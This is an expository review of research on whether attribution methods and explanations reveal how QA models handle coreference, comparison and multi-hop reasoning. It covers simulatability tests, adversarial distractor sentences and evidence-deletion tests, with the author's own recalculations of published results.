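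The integrated gradients scores also drop suddenly. On comparison, the three smaller models score between 82 and 86, while BERT-large and RoBERTa-large score about 34. Those two have 24 layers, and the others have 12 or fewer. The drop might reflect difficulty calculating gradients in deeper networks rather than a change in how the models compare dates. A first check would be whether the attributions in the larger models add up to the change in the output, as they should.

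### How many cases are behind the percentages?

The coreference results seem to come from a small number of questions. The paper does not state how many, so this is an inference from the percentages. Ray Choudhury and colleagues wrote 100 coreference pairs, and alignment scores calculated over all of them would be whole percentages. BERT-small's scores are 83.3% and 33.3%, or five sixths and two sixths, so the number of cases must be a multiple of six. The other models' scores also fit only certain numbers of cases.

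For RoBERTa-large, 33.3% and 69.7% fit 33 cases or 66. It scored 92.0 on the original questions and 70.7 on the edited ones. If these were exact accuracies, it must have answered at least

$$92.0 + 70.7 - 100 = 62.7$$

of the 100 pairs correctly, which leaves 66. The same reasoning gives 48 pairs for BERT-large and 28 for BERT-base. For the two smallest models, several numbers are possible. All of this is further evidence that the alignment scores cover only pairs that a model answered correctly.

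| | Pairs answered correctly, out of 100 | Also passed by occlusion | Also passed by integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 66 | 46 | 22 |
| BERT-large | 48 | 28 | 6 |
| BERT-base | 28 | 12 | 6 |
| BERT-medium | 11, 22 or 33 | 4, 8 or 12 | 9, 18 or 27 |
| BERT-small | 6, 12, 18 or 24 | 2, 4, 6 or 8 | 5, 10, 15 or 20 |

If these numbers are right, RoBERTa-large passed both halves of the coreference test on at best 46 of the 100 pairs, although its alignment score by occlusion was 69.7%. BERT-small's scores come from at most two dozen questions. With 12 questions, a score of 33.3% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 14 to 61%, so the true score could easily be as high as BERT-base's. The comparison scores probably come from much larger samples, because the researchers could swap the comparing words automatically.

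### What were the models doing on Quoref?

The edited passages suggest that the BERT models often answered Quoref questions without resolving references. Ray Choudhury and colleagues tried to reproduce this behavior with a simple hand-written procedure. It picks the sentence most similar to the question, works out what type of answer the question needs, such as a person or a place, and returns a name of that type from the sentence. They tried four ways of picking the sentence. Counting the words it shared with the question worked best, and taking the first sentence of the passage worked worst.

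The best version had an F1 of 21.5 on the coreference questions, far below BERT-small's 50.9, so even the smallest model didn't rely only on this procedure. The models could still have matched words on some questions, or used shortcuts that are harder to write down. Dasigi and colleagues found one such shortcut when they trained a BERT model on the passages without the questions. It reached an F1 of 29.3, higher than the procedure's, almost always by choosing the most frequent name.

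Wu, Moosavi and colleagues (2020), in *Coreference Reasoning in Machine Reading Comprehension*, went further by training models that received only part of the input. If such a model answers a question correctly, the question can be answered without the missing part. They did the same with questions that a program had generated from CoNLL-2012, a dataset of news, conversations and other texts in which experts marked coreference.

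| Share of questions answered correctly (%) | Quoref | Questions from CoNLL-2012 | 200 new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick a random person's name | 9.4 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| See only the question word, such as "who" | 23.0 | 13.1 | 13.6 |
| See the passage but not the question | 21.5 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Train on only the sentence most similar to the question | 50.7 | 9.9 | 35.4 |

The 50.7% figure is the most striking because a model trained on single sentences has no chance to learn how to connect a pronoun in one sentence with a name in another, yet it could answer half of the Quoref questions. Some of these questions might still require coreference within a sentence. One that doesn't asks for the first name of the person who wants to quit their job. The passage says that Frankie calls his employers "to tell them he wants to quit the job", so a model can answer "Frankie" by matching words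 within that sentence.

This result seems to conflict with Dasigi and colleagues' finding that 78% of a sample of 100 Quoref questions required coreference. But they judged whether a reader would need coreference, while Wu and colleagues measured whether a trained model could do without it.

To try to fix this, Wu and colleagues asked a student to write the 200 new questions about existing Quoref passages with many names and pronouns. Each question connects expressions in different sentences. RoBERTa-large's F1 was 79.6 on Quoref and 64.4 on the new questions. RoBERTa-large scored 84.2 on the new questions that the single-sentence model could answer and 53.5 on the rest. The researchers checked 50 of the questions and found them all answerable, but they don't report a human score for comparison, and one person wrote the whole set.

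TASE, a model that can return several separate spans as its answer, improved from 66.5 to 73.0 on the new questions when it first trained on coreference questions from CoNLL-2012. Training first on SQuAD, which has more than four times as many questions, raised its score only to 68.0, so the improvement seems to come from the coreference training and not just from more questions. RoBERTa-large gained about two points from the coreference training, but its score on Quoref itself fell slightly.

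### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the combined test of edited questions and attribution scores on models from 2025 or 2026. In the closest recent study, Hong and Roth paired 1,204 SQuAD questions with a second question about the same passage. They examined whether an explanation of the first answer helps predict the second answer, but did not test a particular reasoning step. Other recent work covers parts of the 2022 experiment.

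Large language models do well on Quoref when only their answers are scored, but these scores don't show whether the models used the coreference chain. Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, tested eight models from 2023 and 2024, which wrote out their reasoning before answering. The best on Quoref, Llama 3.1 70B, had an F1 of 76.9, lower than RoBERTa-large's in 2022, but a second language model judged about 90% of Llama's answers correct. F1 penalises a generative model for adding words, as when it answers "Two field goals between 25 and 40 yards were made" and the accepted answer is "2". In a check of 1,288 answers from four datasets, human judgements had a correlation of 0.85 with those of the best judging model and only 0.40 with F1.

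Language models have also nearly caught up with encoders at marking which expressions in a text refer to the same thing. *Findings of the Fifth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution* (2026) reports that an encoder-based system scored highest, at 77.11, and that fine-tuned language models were less than 3 points behind, compared with 13 points in previous years. A model that is good at this task can still take a shortcut when it answers a question.

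*Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs* (2024) uses a test closer to the edited Quoref passages. For example, one sentence refers to a technician as "he", and the model has to fill in the missing pronoun in a later sentence about the technician. A harder version adds a sentence about somebody else, such as a customer referred to as "she". Adding just one such sentence greatly reduced the accuracy of both RoBERTa-large and Llama 2 70B, although people make almost no mistakes on this task.

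Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, looked for the causes in ten open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They considered three possible influences on a model's choice: the pronoun the text gives for the technician, the most recent pronoun, and the stereotypical pronoun for the job. In the models where they transferred parts of the internal state from one text to another, they found evidence of all three. No single influence explained the choices, but a weighted mix of the three accounted for 91 to 99.5% of them. Resolving a reference and taking a shortcut can therefore both affect the same answer, so asking which of them a model does may be too simple. The mix could be different when a model answers questions about a passage, because this task only involves choosing between "he", "she" and "they".

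The most direct recent evidence on comparing values comes from questions without a passage. Lehmann and colleagues asked ten language models which of two rivers is longer, and also asked for the length of each river. The models would have been right more often if they had compared the lengths they gave. For the smallest models, a formula based on the order of the names, their popularity and their associations with words like "longest" predicted the choice better than the model's own lengths did. The largest models, with 32 billion parameters, chose in line with their lengths more often, especially when the lengths were far apart. Letting the Qwen3 models reason before answering raised their accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points. These results don't carry over directly to reading comprehension, because a passage that states both values would remove the need to remember them.

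Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025), in *More or Less Wrong*, did put the values in the text. They wrote 300 problems about two people, such as how many hours each spends cleaning over several days, and asked six models whether the second person's total was more than, less than or equal to the first's. They then added a sentence with one of these words to the prompt, without changing the numbers. For each possible answer $y$, they measured

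$$\text{DirErr}(y) = \frac{\text{cases where the model wrongly answers } y}{\text{cases where } y \text{ is wrong}}.$$

Without an added sentence, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrongly answered "more" in 26% of the cases where it could make that mistake, and the smallest model, Qwen2.5 3B, did so in 93%. Models usually gave an answer more often when the added sentence contained that word. With "equal" in the prompt, the rate of wrong "equal" answers reached 94% in one case, although models rarely made this mistake otherwise. An attribution method that gave "equal" a high score here would describe the model accurately, but the score would reflect an error rather than a comparison.

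Some of these errors may come from how the prompts were written. The added sentences describe the first person, but the answer must describe the second. A hint that the first person often spends less implies that the second spends more, and in one version this hint raised Claude's wrong "more" answers from 26% to 51%. A model that relied on the hint would answer "more", although Shafiei and colleagues call the increase surprising. When the models could reason freely before answering, most error rates fell below 30%.

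## Do highlighted words predict how a model will behave?

Integrated gradients and occlusion disagreed about the BERT models. One way to judge between conflicting explanation methods is to use each to predict how the model will respond to a changed input, then run the model on that input. If "earlier" has a high attribution score, replacing it with "later" should probably change the answer, while replacing a word with a score near zero should make little difference. An explanation that leads to wrong predictions is a poor guide to the model, even if the highlighted words look sensible.

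Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, call a model simulatable if a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. In their counterfactual simulation test, a person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predicts the model's output for an edited version of the input. Simulation accuracy is the share of correct predictions. A simple formula or a second language model can replace the person, and the results depend heavily on this choice.

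An explanation can fail this test by being too vague to support any prediction, such as "the model used the passage," or by leading to wrong predictions. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) uses "generality" for an explanation's ability to support predictions and "precision" for the accuracy of those predictions.

### Which distracting sentences fool a model?

Mudrakarta and colleagues, who studied the question about the white bricks, used integrated gradients to look for question words that models ignored. Nouns that should have mattered often had low scores, while generic words such as "what" and "many" had high ones. They used these scores to find ways to confuse the models. Putting "in not a lot of words" before every question about a picture lowered one model's accuracy from 61.1% to 35.5%. Using "answer this" instead, whose words had low scores, lowered it only to 55.7%.

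For reading comprehension, they used Jia and Liang's distracting sentences, like the one about Jeff Dean. The model they tested was among the best of its time, with an F1 of 84.6 on SQuAD. They first studied 100 examples. One question asked whose place Kubiak took after Super Bowl XXIV. The word "Super" had a low score, and the model changed its answer when the passage included a sentence about whose place Crowton took after "Champ Bowl XXV". Another question asked where Victoria ranks in Australia by gross state product. "Australia" had a high score, and a sentence about Adelaide's rank in New Zealand didn't change the model's answer.

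They then checked this pattern on 1,000 pairs, each with a question and an added sentence. The model had answered every question correctly without the added sentence, but 508 of the sentences made it answer incorrectly. The researchers set apart the pairs in which the added sentence lacked a high-scoring noun or adjective that appeared in the question.

| Added sentence | Fooled the model | Did not fool it |
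|---|---|---|
| Lacks a high-scoring noun or adjective | 37% | 63% |
| All others | 60% | 40% |

Mudrakarta and colleagues say attacks are 50% more likely to succeed when the added sentence includes the top-scoring nouns, but the percentages in the table imply an increase of about 60%.

As a way of predicting the model's behaviour, though, the pattern is weak. The overall failure rate of 49.2% implies that about 400 of the pairs are in the top row. Somebody who predicted failure for those and success for the rest would be right in

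$$0.4 \times 63\% + 0.6 \times 60\% \approx 61\%$$

of cases, compared with 51% for always predicting success.

Even this gain may not come from the attribution scores. A sentence that lacks one of the question's nouns resembles the question less, so it should be less distracting whatever the noun's score. A fairer comparison would use sentences that lack a low-scoring noun. The researchers also repaired some failed attacks by putting a high-scoring noun back. For the question "Who was Count of Melfi?", a sentence about the mayor of Bracco did not fool the model, but it did once "Bracco" was replaced with "Melfi". However, they show only five such repairs, and in three of them they also moved the sentence to the front of the passage, which could be why the attack then worked.

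### Predicting from the original answer alone

Mudrakarta and colleagues predicted the model's behavior from both the scores and the added sentence. Ye and colleagues set a harder test by using only the explanation of the original answer. They start with a hypothesis about the model, such as "the model compares the two properties that the question asks about". Then they edit the original so that it still reads like ordinary text, run the model on every version, and give the whole set one label based on what the model did. Finally, they try to predict that label from the explanation.

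For the two documentaries, the set consists of the original passage and the three versions that replace one or both mentions of "documentary" with "romance". The model answered "yes" to all four, so the hypothesis is false and the label is $z = 0$. If the answer had changed for at least one version, the label would have been $z = 1$.

To predict the label, Ye and colleagues add up the scores of the words that the edits change. If $P$ is the set of those words, here the two mentions of "documentary", and $s_i$ is the score of word $i$, the total is

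$$f = \sum_{i \in P} s_i .$$

Ye and colleagues predict $z = 1$ if $f$ is above a threshold. For pairwise attribution, they add up the scores of all links that involve a word in $P$. The high scores that both mentions of "documentary" received from integrated gradients and from DiffMask, a method that learns which words it can hide without changing the output, therefore led to the wrong label. Ye and colleagues' own layer-by-layer version of pairwise attribution gave most of the total score to links with the question and little to links involving "documentary", which correctly suggests that the word didn't matter. They note that this explanation had looked much less plausible than the other two.

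The label is lenient because the model can change its answer without comparing anything, or change it to the wrong one. Ye and colleagues chose a two-way label because, in a given set, the words either clearly mattered or didn't matter at all.

They ran this test with RoBERTa models on three kinds of question. The first kind was yes-or-no questions from HotpotQA, such as whether two astronauts are both from Germany. For these, they edited the property the question asked about, such as nationality. They looked through 61 questions and kept the 50 whose passages stated the property explicitly.

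They also tested 50 bridge questions by adding sentences. One question asks what a football organisation voted the father of the footballer Kasper Schmeichel to be in 1992. A model that ignores the part about the father might answer with any award from that year, so the researchers added a sentence saying that Robert Lewandowski was voted the world's best striker, which should not change a good model's answer. They predicted that the model would change its answer if the main part of the question, without the clause that identifies the person, had a large share of the question's total score.

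The last test used 276 SQuAD questions, each with at least four of Jia and Liang's distracting sentences. Ye and colleagues predicted that the model would resist all of them if the names and numbers in the question had high scores.

| Simulation accuracy (%) | Yes-or-no (50 sets) | Bridge (50 sets) | Adversarial SQuAD (276 sets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict the commoner label | 52.0 | 56.0 | 52.1 |
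| Model's confidence in its answer | 64.0 | 66.0 | 58.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 72.0 | 72.0 | 61.6 |
| LIME | 72.0 | 74.0 | 67.7 |
| SHAP | 72.0 | 76.0 | 65.9 |
| Pairwise attribution, all layers at once | 66.0 | 72.0 | 69.4 |
| Pairwise attribution, layer by layer | 84.0 | 78.0 | 70.0 |

Layer-by-layer pairwise attribution has the highest accuracy in every column, but its lead over the best word scores is large only for yes-or-no questions, with 42 sets predicted correctly versus 36. On bridge questions, the difference between 78% and 76% is a single set.

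These accuracies also overestimate how well the methods would predict new cases, because Ye and colleagues chose each method's threshold to give the best accuracy on the same sets they reported. With only 50 sets and many possible thresholds, some will score well by chance. Even if the totals were unrelated to the model's behaviour, the best threshold would be right for about 58% of the yes-or-no sets on average.

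The paper also reports AUC, which avoids this problem because it needs no threshold. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen set with $z = 1$ has a higher total than a randomly chosen set with $z = 0$, so chance would give 50%. On yes-or-no questions, the model's confidence had an AUC of 49.8%, no better than chance, although its accuracy with the best threshold was 64%. Layer-by-layer attribution had an AUC of 87.9%, compared with 75.2% for the best word scores, which came from integrated gradients. The advantage of layer-by-layer attribution on these questions therefore doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. On adversarial SQuAD, the original pairwise method was marginally ahead of the layer-by-layer one (72.5% to 72.1%), so working one layer at a time made no clear difference there.

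Links help most with yes-or-no questions, probably because these ask for a comparison. For bridge questions, it may be enough to know which part of the question the model used, and word scores can show that.

All these predictions depend on someone guessing beforehand which words might matter. Ye and colleagues also reordered the paragraphs, which often changed the model's answer. They suspect the model had learned that the answer tends to be in the first paragraph. None of the attribution methods could have predicted this, because they score words and links between words, and a reordered passage contains the same words.

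### When a second language model makes the prediction

A threshold on a sum can test only the hypothesis it was built for. Hong and Roth instead gave explanations to a language model, GPT-5-mini, and asked it to predict what another model would answer. Each of their 1,204 cases consists of two SQuAD questions about the same passage. GPT-5-mini received both questions and the other model's answer to the first, and predicted that model's answer to the second. It then predicted again with an explanation of the first answer. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the other model's answer, even when that answer was that the passage didn't contain one.

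The other models were Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, all small by current standards. The table shows how many percentage points each type of explanation added.

| Explanation of the first answer | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the most important word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Names the most important sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Names the sentence and a word in it | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
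| Same evidence, rewritten by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Model's own short justification | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Model's own step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

Highlighting single words did not help predict how a model would behave. For Llama, naming a word corrected 58 predictions and made 62 correct ones wrong, while naming a sentence corrected 265 and made 61 wrong. Single words failed because they reveal too little about how the model handles other questions. For example, when a model correctly answered that Arthur Woolf patented a high-pressure engine in 1805, the explanation named "Arthur" as the most important token. Even if that score is faithful, it supports almost no prediction about a different question.

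The success of whole sentences is harder to interpret. For Llama and Qwen, explanations that gave a sentence and a word helped much less than explanations that gave only the sentence, even though they contained all the same information and more. There may also be reason for caution about all these gains, because the prompts printed in the paper contain the two questions and the first answer but not the passage, while the paper's formal description of the test says the predictor gets the passage too. If GPT-5-mini worked from the printed prompts, a quoted sentence gave it part of a passage it didn't otherwise have, and could have helped by answering the second question or by showing what the passage was about.

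Naming a random sentence from the passage raised the accuracy of predictions about Llama by 4.5 points, while naming the sentence chosen by the attribution method raised it by 16.9. The method's sentences were therefore more useful than random ones, but not necessarily because Llama relied on them. The sentence that shared the most words with the first question would have been a stronger control, because it is probably also more informative than a random one. The gain also depended on the predictor. When DeepSeek-R1 made the predictions about Llama, naming the method's sentence added only 3.9 points, while step-by-step reasoning still added 17.9.

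Hong and Roth also tried an approach that gave the predictor the passage. They trained a small model to imitate the answers of one of the larger ones, with or without also training it to reproduce the explanations, and then tested it on the second questions. Training on the sentence explanations changed its accuracy by between −1.0 and +0.2 points. Learning from explanations in training is different from using one in a prompt, but the result fits the suspicion that the quoted sentences had helped mainly by supplying text from the passage.

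### Knowing the passage or knowing the model

Step-by-step reasoning could help for the same reason. One question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, GPT-5-mini predicted that the model would answer 1890. Given the model's reasoning, which included the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, GPT-5-mini correctly predicted that the model would find no answer. But anyone who had read the passage could have supplied that information.

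Hong and Roth gave GPT-5-mini one model's reasoning and asked it to predict another model's answers. If the reasoning helped by revealing how a particular model works, it should be much less useful for predicting a different model.

| Points gained when predicting | With Llama's reasoning | With Mistral's reasoning | With Qwen's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 24.0 | 19.0 | 22.8 |
| Mistral | 16.3 | 18.4 | 17.4 |
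| Qwen | 20.1 | 21.8 | 22.3 |

In each row, the model's own reasoning helps most, but only by 0.4 to 5.0 points. On average, the other models' reasoning provides 87 to 94% of the gain. Hong and Roth compare the numbers down each column and report, for example, that the gain from Llama's reasoning falls from 24.0 for Llama's own answers to an average of 18.2 for the other models' answers. But some of that fall may occur because Mistral's answers are harder to predict from any model's reasoning. Comparing within a row avoids this problem because the answers to be predicted stay the same.

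Most of the gain therefore seems to come from information about the passage, or about how language models in general would read it, rather than about the particular model. Even the small remaining advantage may arise because another model might have answered the first question differently, and its reasoning would then conflict with the answer given to GPT-5-mini.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, removed both complications in a similar experiment without passages. They asked 18 models yes-or-no questions about short descriptions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and then about another patient who differed in one or two respects. The predictor saw both descriptions in full, so an explanation couldn't supply missing facts about the patients. When the researchers swapped in another model's explanation, they used only models that had given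 the same answer. They measured

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}},$$

which is the share of wrong predictions that the explanations put right, after subtracting any they spoiled. An improvement from 80% to 87%, for example, is a gain of 35%.

Models' own explanations again improved simulation accuracy only slightly more than other models' explanations did. The difference was largest for OpenAI's GPT-5 models (35.9% against 31.7%) and smallest for Google's Gemma 3 models (35.0% against 33.2%). Mayne and colleagues take the consistent advantage as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that other models lack. But most of the benefit doesn't require such knowledge, since another model's explanation of the same answer also provides it. Improved simulation accuracy is therefore weak evidence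 that an explanation is faithful unless researchers also test explanations from other sources.

Explanations taken from inside a model don't necessarily predict its behaviour any better. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd behaviour in ordinary uses of language models and tested which edits to the prompt would change it. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of numbers that a piece of code could return in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after two quantities called "max" and "min" were renamed "a" and "b". Claude Opus 4.8 then predicted whether such edits would change the behaviour. Its predictions were no more accurate with any of three tools for reading Gemma's internal state than with the conversation alone. The tools' outputs usually included both the thing that the edit changed and the behaviour, but hardly ever a causal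 link between them. Highlighted words have the same limitation, because someone could see a high score for "max" and still not know what would happen if it were renamed "a".

### People expect models to read as they do

Highlights are mostly meant for people, who bring their own expectations. Psychologists use the term belief bias for the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. For example, people are more likely to reject "if all birds are animals, and no animals can fly, then no birds can fly" than the same argument about cats, although both are logically valid.

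González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, argue that the same bias distorts tests of explanations. If a model is usually right, people can predict its answers by answering the questions themselves, and the explanation will seem to help whatever it shows. The researchers therefore trained a BERT model to behave unexpectedly, by returning the first occurrence in the passage of the question's last word. Asked when the Latin version of the word "Norman" was first recorded, it should answer "recorded". They compared it with an ordinary BERT model trained on SQuAD.

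In total, 123 people recruited online predicted the models' answers. Some saw only the question and passage, while others also saw highlights on the ten words scored highest by either integrated gradients or plain gradients at the real input. Everyone saw the model's actual answer after each prediction, so they could learn how it tended to answer. The table leaves out each person's first 15 predictions, which the researchers treated as practice.

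| Share of people's predictions (%) | Odd model: matched the model | Odd model: matched the true answer | Ordinary model: matched the model | Ordinary model: matched the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 16 | 48 | 45 | 46 |
| Integrated gradients | 58 | 22 | 84 | 88 |
| Plain gradients | 69 | 6 | 79 | 81 |

Without highlights, people predicted the true answer three times as often as the odd model's actual answer, even after seeing the model give strange answers many times. Highlights helped them a great deal, but the best highlighting method depended on the model. Integrated gradients worked best for the ordinary model and plain gradients for the odd one, so researchers who studied only the ordinary model would have recommended the wrong method for finding a model that reads strangely.

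People may have predicted the models' answers without understanding how the models worked. The highlighted words may often have included the answer itself, so people could have just picked it out. The last column supports this. Highlights from integrated gradients raised the share of true answers from 46% to 88%, so they seem to have helped people answer the questions as well as predict the model. The 46% without highlights is surprisingly low for people reading short Wikipedia passages, which suggests that some of them were not trying very hard.

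Hase and Bansal had tried to prevent this by not showing explanations for the examples people had to predict. In their counterfactual test, people saw an explanation of the original and then predicted the output for an edited version. They also chose equal numbers of cases where the model was right and wrong, so that knowing the true answer wouldn't help. Their 32 students predicted whether a model would judge a film review positive or negative, and none of five types of explanation clearly helped. LIME raised accuracy by 1.0 point, with a margin of error of almost 10 points. With margins this wide, a modest benefit is still possible. On a task that used tables of facts about people instead of text, LIME raised accuracy by 11 points.

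González and colleagues argue that people can't learn how a model behaves from a few explained examples, and that they fall back on their own beliefs once the explanations are gone. Showing the highlights during the test can give the answer away, but hiding them may require people to remember too much.

People's opinions of an explanation are no substitute for either test. In Hase and Bansal's study, people's ratings of explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them. González and colleagues found something similar when they asked 48 people to choose the better of two models from their highlights. With integrated gradients, people identified the ordinary model 95% of the time when the alternative was the odd one, but only 52% of the time, hardly better than guessing, when it was a smaller BERT that scored about 20 F1 points lower. With plain gradients, they were right 85%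 of the time in this harder comparison. About half the comments on integrated gradients in the harder comparison complained that the highlighted words were irrelevant, though the researchers note that those words might still be the more faithful ones.

Explanations written in fluent sentences can raise confidence much more than accuracy. In Hong and Roth's *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions that had no accompanying passage. Seeing GPT-4's explanation of a related answer raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some people switched from a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a persuasive detail that did not affect GPT-4's answer. A language model given the same task agreed with people's predictions only about 60%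 of the time, compared with about 50% expected from random guessing. The large gains that GPT-5-mini made from sentences and step-by-step reasoning may therefore be a poor guide to how much the same explanations would help a person.

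## Do models need the evidence for every step?

When a question requires combining several facts, researchers can test a reasoning step more directly than by looking at highlighted words. They can delete the evidence for that step and see whether the model still answers correctly, or they can ask about the step on its own. Recent language models often answer correctly without the evidence for a step, and they sometimes answer a whole question correctly but get one of its parts wrong. Neither result proves that a model skips the step when it has all the evidence.

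The Leo Strauss question has two steps, finding who wrote the book and finding where that person was born. Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt (2022), in *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation*, call each step a hop. They point out that some researchers use the word for a move between documents and others for a move between sections of one document. This ambiguity matters for deletion tests because the tester has to decide how much text to remove for each step.

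### When one paragraph was enough

HotpotQA gives a model ten Wikipedia paragraphs with each question. Crowdworkers wrote the question to require two of them, and a search program picked the other eight because they share words with the question.

Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a BERT model that cannot combine paragraphs. It reads the question with one paragraph at a time, proposes an answer from each, and returns the answer from the paragraph it rates most likely to contain one. Its F1 was 67.1, compared with 69.8 for the best published system at the time. One question asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat a Congolese reserve protects. A reader is expected to learn from one paragraph that the animal is the bonobo, and from another that its former name is "pygmy chimpanzee". But only one of the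 ten paragraphs describes an animal, so the model can answer from that paragraph alone.

People can also answer many questions without all the evidence. On bridge questions, graduate students scored an F1 of 87.4 with all ten paragraphs and 82.1 without one of the two that the question was meant to require. Min and colleagues judged that only 27 of 100 bridge questions required both. Another 35 had distracting paragraphs that were too weak. For example, a question might ask for an animal when the paragraphs mentioned only one. A further 26 contained more clues than a reader needs. Comparison questions were harder to answer without both paragraphs. On questions such as which of two people was born first, the one-paragraph model did hardly better than chance.

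Two other papers from the same year support the same conclusion. Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, trained a model that scores each sentence separately. It picked a sentence containing the answer for 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5.4% for a random choice. Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, checked 50 bridge questions by hand and found that 26 had a shortcut that skips the first step.

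Jiang and Bansal also tested whether a trained model used such shortcuts. In one example, the answer depends on the headquarters of the company where the singer Sachin Warrier once worked. Only one paragraph mentions a headquarters, in Mumbai. When they added a copy of that paragraph, altered to describe a different company with headquarters in Delhi, the model changed its answer to Delhi. Adding such documents across the dataset lowered exact match from 42.3 to 26.7, and in 96.3% of the new errors, the model's answer came at least partly from an added document.

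### Can a model answer without connecting the facts?

The one-paragraph model shows that a high score on HotpotQA is possible without connecting facts, but not how much of another model's score is earned that way. *Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) introduces a test for this that works on any model. It defines disconnected reasoning as handling parts of the evidence separately and then simply pooling the results. In one example, the question asks which country became independent when the Cold War started. A good reader finds that the Cold War started in 1947 and looks for a country that became independent that year. A disconnected reader looks for any sentence about a country's independence, finds India, and answers correctly without knowing when the Cold War started.

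Suppose a question has two supporting facts, $f_1$ and $f_2$. The model answers it once without $f_1$ and once without $f_2$, so it never has both. If the answers are $a_1$ and $a_2$, and $s$ is the model's confidence in each, the test keeps the more confident one:

$$\hat a = \arg\max_{a \in \{a_1, a_2\}} s(a).$$

If $\hat a$ is correct and the model also answered the original question correctly, the test counts this as disconnected reasoning. With more than two facts, the test tries every way of dividing them into two groups and counts the reasoning as disconnected if any division meets these conditions.

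XLNet had an F1 of 71.9 on HotpotQA. According to the test, only 17.5 of those points came from connecting facts, about the same as for a much simpler model, and the other 54.4 came from disconnected reasoning. As a check, Trivedi and colleagues ran the test on a version of XLNet that reads one paragraph at a time, and it kept nearly all of its score.

Lucky guesses probably inflate the 54.4. A model that compares two dates properly has to guess when one is missing, and it will be right about half the time. Comparison questions make up 21% of HotpotQA's development set, according to Jiang and Bansal, so guessing could account for at most about ten of the 54.4 points.

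### Deleting one step at a time

Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *REALHOP*, ran deletion tests on three recent language models, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max. They removed the evidence for one step at a time and left the question and the rest of the text unchanged. Their measure is the Behavioral Necessity Rate, or BNR. It is the share of deletions that stop a model from giving the right answer, counting only questions that the model answered correctly with the full text. Let $I$ be the set of those questions and $H_i$ the steps of question $i$. Let $D_{ih}$ be 1 if the model still answers correctly without the evidence for step $h$, and 0 if it doesn't. Then

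$$\text{BNR} = \frac{1}{|I|} \sum_{i \in I} \frac{1}{|H_i|} \sum_{h \in H_i} (1 - D_{ih}).$$

For example, suppose a model answers two questions correctly. One is the Strauss question. Without the sentence that names the book's author, the model still answers "Germany", but without the sentence about his birth it fails, so one of the two deletions stopped it. The other question has three steps, and all three deletions stop the model. The BNR is

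$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{3}{3}\right) = 75\%.$$

Pooling the five deletions would give 80%. Averaging within each question first keeps longer questions from counting more.

Deleting text might also disrupt a model's answers for reasons unrelated to the step. Tao and colleagues therefore ran a control in which they deleted about the same amount of background text instead. For MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions chain together two to four simpler ones, the two amounts differed by at most five tokens or 5%, whichever was larger. The control matches the amount of deleted text but not its position, since the background text can come from several places.

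The table gives averages over the three models. The last two datasets add misleading chains of facts to make shortcuts harder.

| | BNR (%) | Accuracy, full text (%) | Accuracy, background deleted (%) | Accuracy, one step's evidence deleted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 16.6 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 69.7 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 17.0 | 88.6 | 89.1 | 74.5 |
| MuSiQue | 27.4 | 87.4 | 87.3 | 65.4 |
| FalseCoTQA | 43.5 | 63.8 | 59.9 | 36.3 |
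| Plausible Distractors | 48.9 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 44.8 |

Deleting background text made little difference, so the drops in the last column come from losing the evidence. But on the three standard datasets, the models usually answered correctly without the evidence.

For the models of 2026, 2WikiMultiHopQA has almost the same BNR as HotpotQA, although its makers had reason to think it was harder to shortcut. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020) reports that a BERT model limited to single steps scored 8.7 F1 points lower on 2WikiMultiHopQA than on HotpotQA.

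### Lower than a shortcut would explain

The shortcuts of 2019 cannot by themselves explain such low numbers. A model that skips the first step of a bridge question still needs the sentence that contains the answer, so it would still answer correctly after one of the two deletions and have a BNR of 50%. On MuSiQue, a model that used only the last step's paragraph would have a BNR of 1/2 on two-step questions, 1/3 on three-step questions and 1/4 on four-step questions. Tao and colleagues tested 430, 244 and 116 of these questions, respectively, so the model's overall BNR would be about 41% if it did equally well on all three kinds, whereas the real models averaged 27.4%.

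The models must therefore often have answered correctly without the evidence for the answer itself. On HotpotQA, even if every failure came from deleting that evidence, they answered correctly about two thirds of the time without it.

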